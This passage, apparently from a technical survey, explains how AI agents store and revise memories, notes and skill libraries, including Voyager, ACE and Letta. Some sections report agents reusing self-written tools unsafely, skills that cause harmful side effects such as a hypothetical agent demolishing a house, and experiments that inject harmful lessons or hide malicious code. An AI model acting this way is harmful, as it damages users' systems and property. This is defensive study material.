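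The benefit shrinks when the agent has to judge its own success. For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests and treated passing them as success, so it wrote no lesson when a faulty program passed. On HumanEval, a benchmark of Python problems, 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%.

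Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests on 50 hard problems in the language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% with neither tests nor lessons, 68% with both, and 52% with lessons alone. The gap between 60% and 52% is only four problems, so it may be partly chance. But their explanation is plausible. They suggest that without tests the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct, and it kept making harmful changes.

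Lessons may also fail to help even when the signal is sound. On a simulated shopping site, agents hadn't improved after four attempts and their lessons weren't useful, so Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment. The agents needed to try quite different searches, and describing the last failure didn't help them find any.

### What the pointers can prove

The memory stream is much easier to audit than MemGPT's free-text notes because each reflection links to specific dated entries. Park and colleagues used the stream to check how news had spread. By the end of the simulation, 13 of the 25 agents said they knew about the party, and the researchers found the conversation behind each claim. Using the same method, they found that six of 453 answers about whether agents knew each other were false.

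A conclusion is harder to check than a fact. The pointer from "dedicated to his research" to "is reading a book on gentrification" shows which entry the model cited, but not that the conclusion follows, since Klaus may be reading the book because of a deadline. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an output from what supports it, and note that a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. The model also writes the citation numbers itself, in the same output as the insight. A program can confirm that entry 15 exists, but someone still has to judge whether it is good evidence, and Liu and Zhao found that such citations were often insufficient.

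An auditor who follows the pointers also sees only the evidence in favour of the claim. If Klaus skipped the library for three afternoons, the stream contains observations of that, but nothing connects them to the claim that he is dedicated. To find them, the auditor has to search separately for evidence against the claim.

The stream doesn't reliably show what the agent read before a particular decision. Each entry keeps only its latest retrieval time, so each new retrieval overwrites the previous time. An auditor can see that the library notice existed, but may not be able to tell whether it was in the prompt when the agent set out. Park and colleagues recommend that platforms keep an audit log of inputs and outputs, mainly to deter misuse, and such a log would also show what was in the prompt for each decision.

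### The four questions for both designs

*MemEngine* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt both designs in one software library, where developers can swap one for the other. The two designs differ on all four questions.

| | Generative Agents | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| What may the model write? | Importance ratings, plans and reflections, but no changes to existing text | Short lessons about failed attempts |
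| What triggers a write? | Each new entry triggers a rating, and a sum of ratings above 150 triggers reflection | A failed attempt, according to the task, a fixed rule or the agent's own tests |
| What checks it? | Nothing checks a rating or whether the evidence supports a reflection | Nothing checks the lesson, but the next attempt gets a new score |
| Which original record survives? | Every observation, in the same stream as the reflections | None that the design requires, beyond the transcript of the current attempt |

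A bad conclusion can be partly undone. A program could follow the pointers backwards from a false entry and list every reflection that cites it, including reflections built on those reflections. Park and colleagues describe no such pointers for plans or the agent's cached self-description, so someone who removed the claim that Klaus enjoys the book would still have to regenerate his self-description and check his plans by hand.

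## Voyager: a growing library of code written by the agent

A skill library stores procedures, as code or instructions, that an agent writes and later retrieves. If a procedure is stored as code, the agent can run it again and see whether it works, which it can't do with a written reflection. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an early skill library for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. Their agent, also called Voyager, runs mainly on GPT-4, plays without human direction and keeps most of what it learns about the game as code.

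### From a proposed task to a stored skill

One of Voyager's skills crafts a stone shovel. A skill like this goes through six steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt describes the agent's inventory, health and surroundings, lists the tasks it has completed and failed, and asks for something new that isn't too hard.
2. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. The prompt includes basic commands, such as mining a block, and relevant skills from the library. It also asks for generic code, because later functions will reuse it.
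3. The function runs in the game. In one printed example, the game reported that the shovel needed two more sticks and the sticks needed two more planks. GPT-4 receives such messages, along with any programming errors, and revises the code. The shovel program checks for sticks and planks, and mines an acacia log if it is short of planks.
4. A second GPT-4 prompt acts as a critic. It receives the task and the agent's current state, and judges whether the agent has succeeded. If not, it suggests a fix and GPT-4 revises the code again. After four rounds without success, the agent moves on to another task.
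5. If the critic approves, Voyager saves the function. GPT-3.5 writes a description of it, and Voyager indexes the function by the meaning of that description.
6. For a later task, GPT-3.5 drafts a rough plan. Voyager retrieves the five skills whose descriptions best match the plan and the latest feedback from the game, and GPT-4 can call them in its new code. A program for digging up clay, for example, could call the shovel skill instead of working out the recipe again.

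### What the critic and the library contributed

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agent designs that Wang and colleagues adapted to the game. When they switched off Voyager's parts one at a time, removing the critic cut the number of items found by 73%. That drop doesn't show how much the critic improved the library, because the critic also decides when the agent retries a task and when it moves on.

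Without the library, the agent did well at first but then tended to plateau. The table shows how many rounds the agent needed to reach each level of tools, averaged over three runs.

| Level | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tools | 6 | 7 |
| Stone tools | 11 | 9 |
| Iron tools | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond tools | 102, in one run of three | Not reached |

The library made little difference for simple tools, which take only a few steps. It seems to have helped more with iron and diamond tools, which build on earlier ones, but the diamond result comes from a single run.

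Wang and colleagues also emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it four new tasks. With its library, it completed every task in every run, averaging 18 to 21 rounds. Without the library, it averaged 26 to 36 rounds and failed one of twelve attempts. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which failed all twelve attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's skills.

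These experiments used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. A newer model may write the shovel program correctly without help, so the gains are a poor guide to what a library would add today.

### What a passed check establishes

The critic's approval shows that a program probably worked once, in one place and with one inventory. The shovel program would have passed in a savanna, where acacia trees grow. If the agent later ran it in a spruce forest without any planks, its search for an acacia log could fail.

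The check also does little to detect side effects. A program that took its log from the wall of another player's house would produce the same shovel, and a critic that checked only for the shovel could approve it. This matters little in a game. Wang and colleagues call Minecraft "safe and harmless" and note that people would have to add safety constraints before using the design on physical robots.

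The critic can also misjudge whether the agent has completed a task. It sometimes did not count spider string in the agent's possession as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. This kind of error keeps a working skill out of the library and wastes some of the agent's time. Wrongly approving a program is worse, because the agent may build other programs on it.

### How a flaw spreads through the library

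Suppose an agent writes a skill called collectWood that breaks the nearest wooden block without checking whether the block belongs to a tree or a building. The agent tests the skill in a forest, where the nearest wooden block always belongs to a tree, and then writes three more skills that use it.

| Skill | Skills it calls | What the critic looks for |
|---|---|---|
| collectWood | None | Wood |
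| makeSticks | collectWood | Sticks |
| makePickaxe | collectWood, makeSticks | A pickaxe |
| mineIron | makePickaxe | Iron ore |

All four skills pass. If the agent later runs mineIron in a village without a pickaxe, it may tear down part of a house for the wood to make one. The code of mineIron contains nothing about wood, so reading it alone would not reveal the problem, and neither would testing it in the forest again.

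Shared code also makes repairs easier. Correcting collectWood corrects every skill that calls it, whereas someone correcting a false reflection in Smallville would have to find and rewrite each conclusion based on it. But GPT-4 sees the code of the skills that Voyager retrieves, so it may copy a few lines instead of calling the skill, and a later repair won't fix the copy. A repair can also break skills that call the corrected one. If the new collectWood stops when it finds no tree, makeSticks may fail in places where it used to work. Catching such failures would require retesting every skill that depends on the changed one, and Voyager has no step for this.

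### Tools that worked and were still unsafe

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which found that accumulated memories can weaken an agent's safety, also tested what happens when agents reuse tools they have written. The researchers built 25 cases, each around a different kind of software vulnerability, and gave the agent two similar tasks in each. In one case, the agent first extracts an ordinary archive and may save its code as a reusable tool. It then has to extract another archive, which might contain a file with a path such as "../etc/passwd". Code that doesn't check the path would write the file outside the chosen folder and could overwrite a system file.

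Eight models took the test, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether each agent had handled the second task unsafely. On average, it rated 65.5% of cases unsafe, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself to 76% for GPT-4o. The "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is roughly the result for the worst model, not the average.

In about 34.5% of cases, the tool itself was vulnerable. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a security check. Scanning the stored tools would therefore miss almost half of the unsafe cases. In another example, an agent wrote a tool that finds personal details such as names and phone numbers in customer data, and later used it on medical data. The tool missed ages and postal codes, which can help identify a patient.

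The percentages are rough. Each case is worth four percentage points, the cases were designed to invite vulnerabilities, and a single model judged them, looking for potential vulnerabilities rather than actual damage. The results also don't show how much of the risk comes from reuse, which would require a comparison with agents that write a new tool for every task. Still, they support the idea that a tool can work without being safe to use elsewhere.

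Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool before the agent stores it, and having another model check it again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting. They haven't tested either safeguard, but for tools that agents import from the internet, they did test the simpler measure of telling the model to assess a software project's safety before turning it into a tool. Without that instruction, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time when given popular projects with malicious code hidden in them. The instruction raised that model's refusal rate to 69%.

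### Self-written skills on office and technical work

Skills for current agents are often folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or reference files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such skills help on 87 automatically tested tasks in areas such as finance, cybersecurity and office work. Across 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, skills curated by experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

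For three of these combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills and then attempt the task using only those skills. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Agent program and model | Pass rate without skills | Change with self-written skills | Change with curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | −8.1 | +18.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | −11.3 | +19.7 |
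| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | −11.5 | +24.8 |

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review, cites SkillsBench for a much smaller average loss with self-written skills, 1.3 points. That figure appears to come from an earlier version of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that SkillsBench has since replaced some tasks and changed others, so results from different versions aren't directly comparable. In both sets of results, agents did worse with self-written skills than with no skills.

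Li and colleagues examined the agents' runs and found several causes. Some agents never discovered the skills they had written. Writing them also took effort away from the task, and some of the skills were wrong but written with confidence.

The SkillsBench test is harder than Voyager's in one respect, because its agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, while Voyager saves a program only after it appears to have worked. The SkillsBench agents also spent effort writing skills that they did not go on to reuse across many later tasks. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting advice that a model writes in advance, but weaker evidence against saving procedures that have succeeded.

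### Testing a skill before it enters the library

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes AutoSkill, which extracts a candidate skill from each session, whether or not the agent completed the task. It then adds the candidate to the library, merges it with a similar skill or discards it. Merging saves space, but it can also add a lesson from a failed session to a skill that worked before. AutoSkill saves a snapshot of each version, so someone could restore the old one.

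At the other extreme, *AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence from several tasks before accepting a change. It compares failed attempts with successful ones to work out what the agent should have done differently. It then writes the correction as a rule for one decision, a skill with several steps, or a subagent that handles part of the task separately. Each part of the correction links to the passages in the agent's logs that support it.

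AutoRefine then runs two checks on the candidate. The first tests whether it does what its type requires, such as whether a rule applies in the right situations. The second reruns two sets of tasks with and without the candidate. The candidate must raise the total score on tasks like those that exposed the problem, and it must not lower the score on any task in a set where the agent should keep behaving as before.

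In the village example, a task that penalized damage to houses would block the flawed collectWood, but only if the set included such a task. Qiu and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the cases they rerun.

With GPT-5.6-terra, AutoRefine succeeded on 80.6% of tasks in TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under constraints, compared with 50% for the strongest alternative. Removing the rerun gate lowered the success rate by 16.1 percentage points. In a longer test, the success rate on unseen tasks stayed between 89% and 91% after the library was built up from 60 other tasks, with no net loss on tasks already solved. This tests drift better than a single before-and-after score does, although 60 tasks is still few compared with what an agent would handle in long-term use.

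The current version of AutoRefine does not remove or merge old skills. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) adapted an earlier maintenance procedure from the project, which counts how often each skill appears in a prompt and how often those attempts succeed, and periodically removes the lowest-scoring skills. This score can mislead because a useless skill that appears mainly on easy tasks will score higher than a useful one that appears mainly on hard tasks.

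### SELM: admission, retirement and a graveyard

*SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) stores skills as written instructions rather than programs. After each batch of training tasks, a model reviews the agent's attempts and proposes to add, edit or delete skills, or to vote existing ones up or down. The agent then tries a separate set of tasks with the revised library, and SELM keeps the revision only if the score improves.

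Each skill carries a confidence score, which changes by one with each vote, and a utility score u, which follows the results of the tasks that used it:

u ← 0.6u + 0.4r̄

Here r̄ is the average score on those tasks in the latest update. A skill with a utility of 0.8 that then averages 0.2 falls to 0.56 after one update, 0.42 after two and 0.33 after three, so it takes several bad batches to erase a good record. SELM retires a skill when its utility falls below a set threshold or its confidence below zero. The skill moves to a "graveyard", and its name can't return to the library. By default, the library holds at most 30 active skills.

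Hu and colleagues tested these rules on spreadsheet tasks with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full SELM | 56.5% |
| Without the graveyard | 50.4% |
| Without the utility score | 46.3% |
| Without the admission test | 42.5% |

In the paper's main comparison, the same model scored 44.3% without any skills, so the library without the admission test appears to have been no better than no library, and perhaps slightly worse.

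The number of skills mattered less than their quality. In a run with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, SELM doubled the library from five skills to ten, but accuracy on the selection tasks stayed at 17.5%. After SELM added two more skills and voted down four, accuracy rose to 30%. It is unclear why the admission rule kept the first five additions when accuracy had not improved. The rule may have used a score that gives credit for partly solved tasks, which could have risen while accuracy stayed the same.

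The graveyard blocks advice by name, so a model could bring back the same bad advice under a different name. The admission test would then have to catch it again.

In SELM's tests on SkillsBench, self-written skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's score rather than lowering it. The model fully solved 31.5% of tasks without skills, 34.5% with skills that a model wrote once and never revised, and 50.7% with SELM. The skills went straight into the prompt in these runs, so the agent didn't have to find them. Hu and colleagues used a different split and set-up from Li and colleagues, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. But the gap between 34.5% and 50.7% suggests that self-written skills can help a good deal when the system keeps testing them against results.

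### Skill-V: skills that experience can contradict

A skill such as "check the fridge for food" is hard to prove wrong, because it doesn't specify when it applies or what should happen if an agent follows it. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a contract with a version number. The contract lists the conditions under which the skill applies and the behaviour that a program should be able to observe, such as required steps and forbidden actions.

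After each task, Skill-V checks the agent's attempt against the applicable contracts and compares the result with the actual outcome. The contracts may be too permissive if a failed attempt satisfies them, or too strict if a successful attempt violates them. In either case, a model proposes a revision.

Skill-V checks the revision against a limited store of past attempts. Compared with the old contract, the new one must not conflict with the outcomes more often, reject a larger share of successful attempts, or score lower on balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight. If the revision passes, Skill-V saves it as a new version.

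This check covers less than AutoRefine's rerun. Skill-V tests whether the revised contract would have predicted the outcomes of old attempts, but the agent made those attempts with the old procedure. If a revision also changes the procedure, the old attempts don't show whether the new steps work. New skills get even less scrutiny, because the agent can use them before they have a contract.

Skill-V succeeded on 95.3% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and 85.9% in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Unlike Voyager, it also trains the model's weights, so part of its success comes from training. To isolate the library's effect, Ma and colleagues froze the trained model and changed only the library. The model succeeded on 78.6% of ALFWorld tasks with no skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one, so revising the library added about six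 percentage points.

Adding skills without revising them lowered the success rate on ALFWorld tasks to 68.8%, compared with 73.4% for a version with a fixed library. When Ma and colleagues removed the check on revisions, the system accepted 46 revisions instead of 10. Nine of the 46 made at least one of the measures worse, and the success rate fell to 75%.

A large library can still perform well. A competing system, Skill1, scored 97.5% on ALFWorld with 5,000 skills, slightly more than Skill-V scored with about 200. A skill in one system may not be equivalent to a skill in the other, but the comparison suggests that careful maintenance does more to keep a library small enough to inspect than to achieve the highest score.

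### What an auditor can check

Code is the easiest kind of memory to examine. An auditor can read a function, run it in an isolated environment, compare it with an earlier version and list everything that calls it with ordinary software. MemGPT's note about high-speed activities can only be read. Running a program can also reveal an error after the record of its creation is gone. Voyager doesn't need to keep the run in which a skill first passed, because anyone can test the skill again in a new world.

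Reviewing a whole library takes far more work than reviewing one function because skills can be combined. SELM allows at most 30 skills, which can form 435 pairs. The agent receives three skills at a time by default, and 30 skills can form 4,060 sets of three, although SELM's task categories rule some out. A library of 200 skills has 19,900 pairs, and one of 5,000 has about 12.5 million.

When skills are code, an auditor checking for interactions can look only at functions that call each other or change the same files. Skills written in prose are harder to separate, because any two in the same prompt can affect how the model interprets the other. For example, one skill might be to delete temporary files and another to save drafts in the temporary folder. Each passes review on its own, but an agent that follows both deletes its drafts.

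Automatic tests take less effort than human review, but they cover only what someone thought to test. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, finds that benchmarks still tend to report final performance, with too little information about how a library changed or what safety problems it created. An auditor with only a final score can't tell whether the agent corrected a flawed skill or added a workaround on top of it.

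### Four ways to control a skill library

| | Voyager | AutoRefine | SELM | Skill-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may the model write? | Programs and their descriptions | Rules, skills and subagents | Written skills and votes on them | Written skills and their contracts |
| What triggers a write? | A success, according to the critic | A correction that a batch of attempts supports | The end of a training batch, with slower updates over longer periods | A failed task, or a contract that disagrees with the outcome |
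| What checks it? | The game's feedback and a critic, on one task | A check of its type, then reruns of related tasks | The whole library's score on separate tasks | For a revision, past attempts. For a new skill, nothing tests its usefulness before use |
| Which original record survives? | The program and lists of completed and failed tasks, with no requirement to keep the full run | The evidence behind each correction and the tasks for retesting it | Up to 50 retired skills, with no requirement to keep old attempts | A limited store of attempts, with numbered versions of each skill |

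AutoRefine gives an auditor the most information, because its evidence links and retained tasks show why a skill was added to the library and how to retest it. Voyager's programs are the easiest to run, but an auditor has to work out where each one is safe to use.

Restoring an old version of a skill changes only what the agent does next. If the flawed collectWood has already torn down a house, someone still has to rebuild it, and they need a log of the agent's actions to find out which skill caused the damage.

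## Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE: rewriting the notes or adding to them

A skill library stores each skill separately, so a bad edit to one leaves the text of the others intact. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) instead keeps all of a model's lessons in one document, which may contain strategies, worked solutions and code snippets. The model rewrites the whole document after every task.

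### One document, rewritten after every task

The basic version of Dynamic Cheatsheet repeats two steps:

ỹᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, ỹᵢ)

The generator, Gen, answers question x with the notes M in its prompt. The curator, Cur, then reads the notes, the question and the answer ỹ, and writes the next version of the notes. Both are the same model with different prompts. Du's general formula for updating memory also included feedback from the environment and a reward, but this update uses neither. The curator isn't given the correct answer, so it has to judge whether the solution was right and worth keeping.

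A second version adds retrieval. For each new question, a program finds the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them. The curator uses these to revise the notes before the generator answers.

The best result came from the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with a minimal prompt, 19% with a more detailed prompt and empty notes, and 99% with the retrieval version. Early on, it wrote a Python program that tries every combination, saved it in its notes, and reused it on later puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never saved such a program and only improved from 12% to 14%.

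More of the gain on mathematics exams comes from the prompt. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 23.3% to 50.0% with a detailed prompt and the notes. With the same prompt and empty notes, it scored 36.7%, so the notes account for four more correct answers. On a larger set of 133 AIME questions, it scored 30.1% with empty notes and 38.4% with the basic version. It did about as well, at 39.1%, when a program pasted similar past questions and answers into the prompt unedited.

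The notes can also lower accuracy. GPT-4o scored 51.6% on a set of engineering questions with empty notes and 44.0% with the basic version. Suzgun and colleagues warn that a faulty rule of thumb in the notes can lead to errors on every similar question.

They also noticed a problem with the rewriting itself. Models read long texts better than they reproduce them, and the curator sometimes abbreviated the old notes by writing a phrase such as "Previous content [...] preserved" in place of the text. That text was then lost, because the basic version of the system keeps no earlier copy for the curator to consult.

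### Brevity bias and context collapse

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that rewriting loses information. The first is brevity bias, the tendency of repeated revision to produce short, generic instructions. The paper cites a study of prompts for writing software tests, where successive revisions kept producing nearly the same sentence, along the lines of "create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". That sentence applies to any program and omits the details of the one being tested.

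Context collapse is more abrupt. Zhang and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, such as those for payments, music and files. At step 60, the notes held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached without notes.

This is a single case study, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often such collapses happen. In their main comparison, though, Dynamic Cheatsheet raised the agent's average score on AppWorld from 42.4% to 51.9%. It is unclear why 122 tokens of notes did worse than none. Part of the gap may be chance, and part may come from a prompt that still tells the agent to rely on its notes when they contain almost nothing.

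Even a small risk of collapse adds up over many rewrites, just as small risks add up over MemGPT's repeated summaries. If the model rewrote the notes once per task, and each rewrite had a 1% chance of destroying most of them, the chance of at least one collapse would be about 45% after 60 tasks and 87% after 200.

### How ACE adds an entry

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, ACE, splits the notes into numbered entries and stops the model from rewriting them all at once. They call the collection a playbook. Each entry has an identifier, a short text, and two counters for how often it helped or harmed. An update goes as follows:

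1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and points out which entries it used.
2. The reflector examines the attempt, together with any error messages, test results or correct answer available. It works out what went wrong, states a lesson, and tags the entries used as helpful, harmful or neutral. It can refine its analysis over several rounds.
3. The curator compares the lesson with the playbook and writes only what is missing.
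4. Ordinary code adds the new entries and changes the counters, leaving the text of existing entries alone.
5. From time to time, a separate step looks for entries with nearly the same meaning and removes the duplication.

In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 fills all three roles. The curator's output stays short as the playbook grows, so updates are cheaper. On a financial task, ACE took 5,503 seconds and cost $2.90 to process the questions, compared with 65,104 seconds and $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

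One of the examples in ACE's prompts involves an agent that has to add up payments to its user's roommates. It searches the payment descriptions for words like "rent" and arrives at 79 instead of 1,068. It should have looked up the roommates in the phone's contacts. Suppose the playbook had recommended the search in the first place. With invented identifiers and counts, the update would look like this:

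| | Entry | Helpful | Harmful | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | pay-00007 | 2 | 0 | Find payments to roommates by searching descriptions for "rent" or "utilities". |
| After | pay-00007 | 2 | 1 | Find payments to roommates by searching descriptions for "rent" or "utilities". |
| After | pay-00019 | 0 | 0 | Identify roommates from the phone's contacts, never from payment descriptions. |

The playbook now contains the right advice, but the wrong advice is still there. On the next such task, the agent reads both entries, and the wrong one looks mostly helpful because of its counters.

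### Results with and without correct answers

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE in two settings. In the offline setting, ACE builds the playbook on training tasks before the test. In the online setting, it answers each test question and then learns from it. The table gives average scores with DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld and on two financial tests, FiNER and Formula.

| Test | Feedback to the system | No notes | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
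|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, offline | Correct answers | 42.4% | Not tested | 59.4% |
| AppWorld, offline | Execution only | 42.4% | Not tested | 57.2% |
| AppWorld, online | Execution only | 42.4% | 51.9% | 56.1% |
| Finance, offline | Correct answers | 69.1% | Not tested | 81.9% |
| Finance, offline | No correct answers | 69.1% | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Finance, online | Correct answers | 69.1% | 71.8% | 76.6% |
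| Finance, online | No correct answers | 69.1% | 65.4% | 72.9% |

In the paper's headline comparison, ACE scores 59.5% on AppWorld online, 7.6 points ahead of Dynamic Cheatsheet. ACE started that run with a playbook from offline training. Without that playbook, its lead is 4.2 points.

On AppWorld, withholding the correct answers lowered ACE's score by only about two points, because running the code reveals many mistakes. Financial questions provide less feedback. In FiNER, the model labels figures in company filings with one of 139 categories, and a wrong label produces no error message. Learning online without answers, ACE scored 67.3% on FiNER, below the 70.7% baseline and slightly below Dynamic Cheatsheet's 68.3%. Its average in the table stays above the baseline only because it gained 11 points on Formula, which tests financial calculations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading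 signals can pollute the playbook when reliable feedback is missing.

### How much the write rule contributed

The most direct evidence for adding entries is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of ACE with and without incremental updates. On AppWorld's easier test set, the average of two completion scores was 53.3% with no playbook, 56.9% when ACE lacked incremental updates, and 70.3% when it had them. The change of write rule therefore accounts for 13.4 of the 17 points gained. The other parts added less in a separate test on the whole benchmark, where the reflector contributed 1.7 points and repeated passes over the training tasks contributed another 2.6. These results cover one model on one benchmark, but the effect of the write rule is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

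In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues told a reflector to produce harmful lessons and ran it at fixed intervals during offline training on FiNER. Accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful lessons and 76.1% with harmful lessons at one in every five steps, still well above the 70.7% baseline. It fell below the baseline, to 66.7%, only when the harmful lessons came at every step.

That is reassuring about occasional errors, but the 78.3% score comes from training with correct answers, so the reflector could draw sound lessons from the remaining steps. A model that misunderstands a type of task and has no correct answers to check against may write the same bad lesson repeatedly. A lesson that rarely applies but causes serious damage when it is used would also have little effect on average accuracy.

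### What additions leave unsolved

When a model rewrites the whole document, one bad output can erase everything. In ACE, an ordinary curator call can at worst add bad entries, and a reviewer can list exactly which ones. An entry's wording also stays fixed between clean-ups, so its meaning doesn't drift through repeated rewriting.

Wrong entries are harder to remove. A code review titled *ACE*, from the Commonplace project, found that the curator in one version of the released software can only add entries. The code recognises the names of operations for updating, merging and deleting entries, but does nothing when it receives them. The counters have no automatic effect, so a high harmful count doesn't remove an entry or hide it from the generator. The curator receives summary statistics based on the counters, and a person can inspect them.

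The counters' accuracy also depends on the model's judgment. The generator names the entries it used, and the reflector decides whether they helped. If an entry influenced the answer but the generator didn't name it, neither of its counters changes. If the reflector blames the wrong entry, sound advice gets a bad record. Having the correct answer or test results makes these judgments easier by showing whether the attempt succeeded, but doesn't show which entry was responsible.

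Removing near-duplicates, an optional step in the released code, brings back some of the risks of rewriting. A program groups entries that are close in meaning, and then a model merges each group into one entry and adds up the counters. The two entries about roommates cover the same subject in similar words, so the program might group them even though they give opposite advice. The model's output would then determine which advice is kept, and the merged entry would have the combined counts of both.

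### When the notes only grow

A playbook that rarely loses entries can outgrow the context window. In *RIZZ*, Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) compared ACE with their own memory system, using Claude Haiku 4.5. On StreamBench, which tests learning from a stream of tasks, ACE's playbook grew beyond 130,000 tokens, and ACE averaged 0.17, against 0.60 for the same model without memory. On TRACE, which mixes several kinds of task, the playbook eventually exceeded the model's 200,000-token window, and ACE scored 0.05, against 0.64 without memory. On τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, ACE raised the score slightly, from 0.352 to 0.370.

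Goel and colleagues had an interest in showing ACE's weaknesses. A limit on the playbook's length might also have prevented the worst of these failures. Zhang and colleagues describe such a limit, and say that ACE merges and prunes older or less useful entries when the playbook reaches it. They tried limits from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens on FiNER, and accuracy stayed between 78.3% and 78.6%. But the Commonplace review found no enforced pruning in the version it examined, only a token budget stated in the curator's prompt. Anyone who uses that version for long would have to add a hard limit and decide which entries to remove.

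### The four questions for both systems

| | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| What may the model write? | The entire document, including deletions | New entries and tags on old ones, plus merged entries if the optional clean-up is on |
| What triggers a write? | Every task | A reflection on each task, if it yields something the playbook lacks |
| What checks it? | The curator's own opinion of the answer | Code checks the format. Feedback informs the lesson, but no test has to pass before an entry takes effect |
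| Which original record survives? | None in the basic version. The retrieval version keeps past questions and the model's answers | The released code saves attempts, model outputs and intermediate playbooks |

In offline runs, the released ACE code also periodically scores the playbook on a separate set of tasks and saves the best version. A developer can go back to that version if later entries make the agent worse, but the scores don't identify which entry is at fault.

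An ACE entry doesn't record which task or reflection produced it, so an auditor has to search the run's logs to find out. The entry's identifier may not be enough to trace it either. According to the *ACE* review, numbering restarts at 1 even when a run begins with an existing playbook, so two different entries could end up with the same identifier.

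## Letta and OpenClaw: memory kept as ordinary files

MemGPT and ACE each gave the model a few special operations for changing its memory. Many agents today instead keep their memory in a folder of Markdown files (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists) and edit it with the same tools they use on any other file. Anthropic announced a file-based memory tool for its Claude models in September 2025. Letta has since moved its agents' memory into files. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's machine and can reply in chat apps, also keeps its memory in files.

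When memory is kept as ordinary files, anyone can read it in a text editor. But files also make large edits easy. MemGPT's replace function changed one phrase per call, while an agent with a command line can rewrite twenty files with one script.

These products change quickly. In June 2026 OpenClaw's nightly memory process was off unless the user turned it on, according to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*. By the end of July it was on by default.

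### Letta's memory blocks

Letta first turned MemGPT's "human" and "persona" sections into a general unit called a memory block. Each block has a label, text, a size limit and an optional description of how the model should use it. Letta also lets a developer mark a block as read-only, so only the developer can change it. MemGPT's persona section had no such protection.

One of Letta's example tools replaces a writable block's entire text with whatever the model supplies, much as Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites its notes. Agents can also share a block, so a background agent can rewrite text that another agent relies on.

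### From blocks to a git repository

As of November 2026, all Letta agents keep their memory as files in a git repository, which Letta's *MemFS* describes. Git is a version-control program that programmers use to track changes to code. It saves changes as commits, each of which records what changed, when, and under whose name, along with a short message. Letta moved to files because the older memory functions restricted what agents could do. With files, an agent can process its memory with scripts or divide the work among several helper agents.

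Letta loads the files at the top level of the folder into the agent's prompt on every turn. These files include the agent's persona, facts about the user and critical rules. Older agents keep them in a folder called "system". Folders with their own index stay out of the prompt until the agent opens them.

The agent can therefore change what it sees on each turn just by moving a file. If it moves a rule about email into a reference folder, the wording stays the same, but the rule may not be in the prompt when the agent next writes an email. Comparing the old and new text would not reveal this kind of drift.

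After editing a file, the agent commits the change. A cloud agent also pushes the commit to Letta's server, which makes the edit part of its memory on every computer. Agents can also share a repository. According to Letta's *Shared memory*, once one agent commits and pushes a change, others can pull it into their own copies, so a mistake can spread in the same way.

Two background processes also write to memory. The first reviews recent conversations from time to time and saves what seems important. It works in a separate copy of the files and merges its changes without human approval. Git detects a conflict when two copies change the same lines differently, but it doesn't check whether a change is true. If the process records a preference incorrectly on a line that no other copy has changed, the merge still succeeds.

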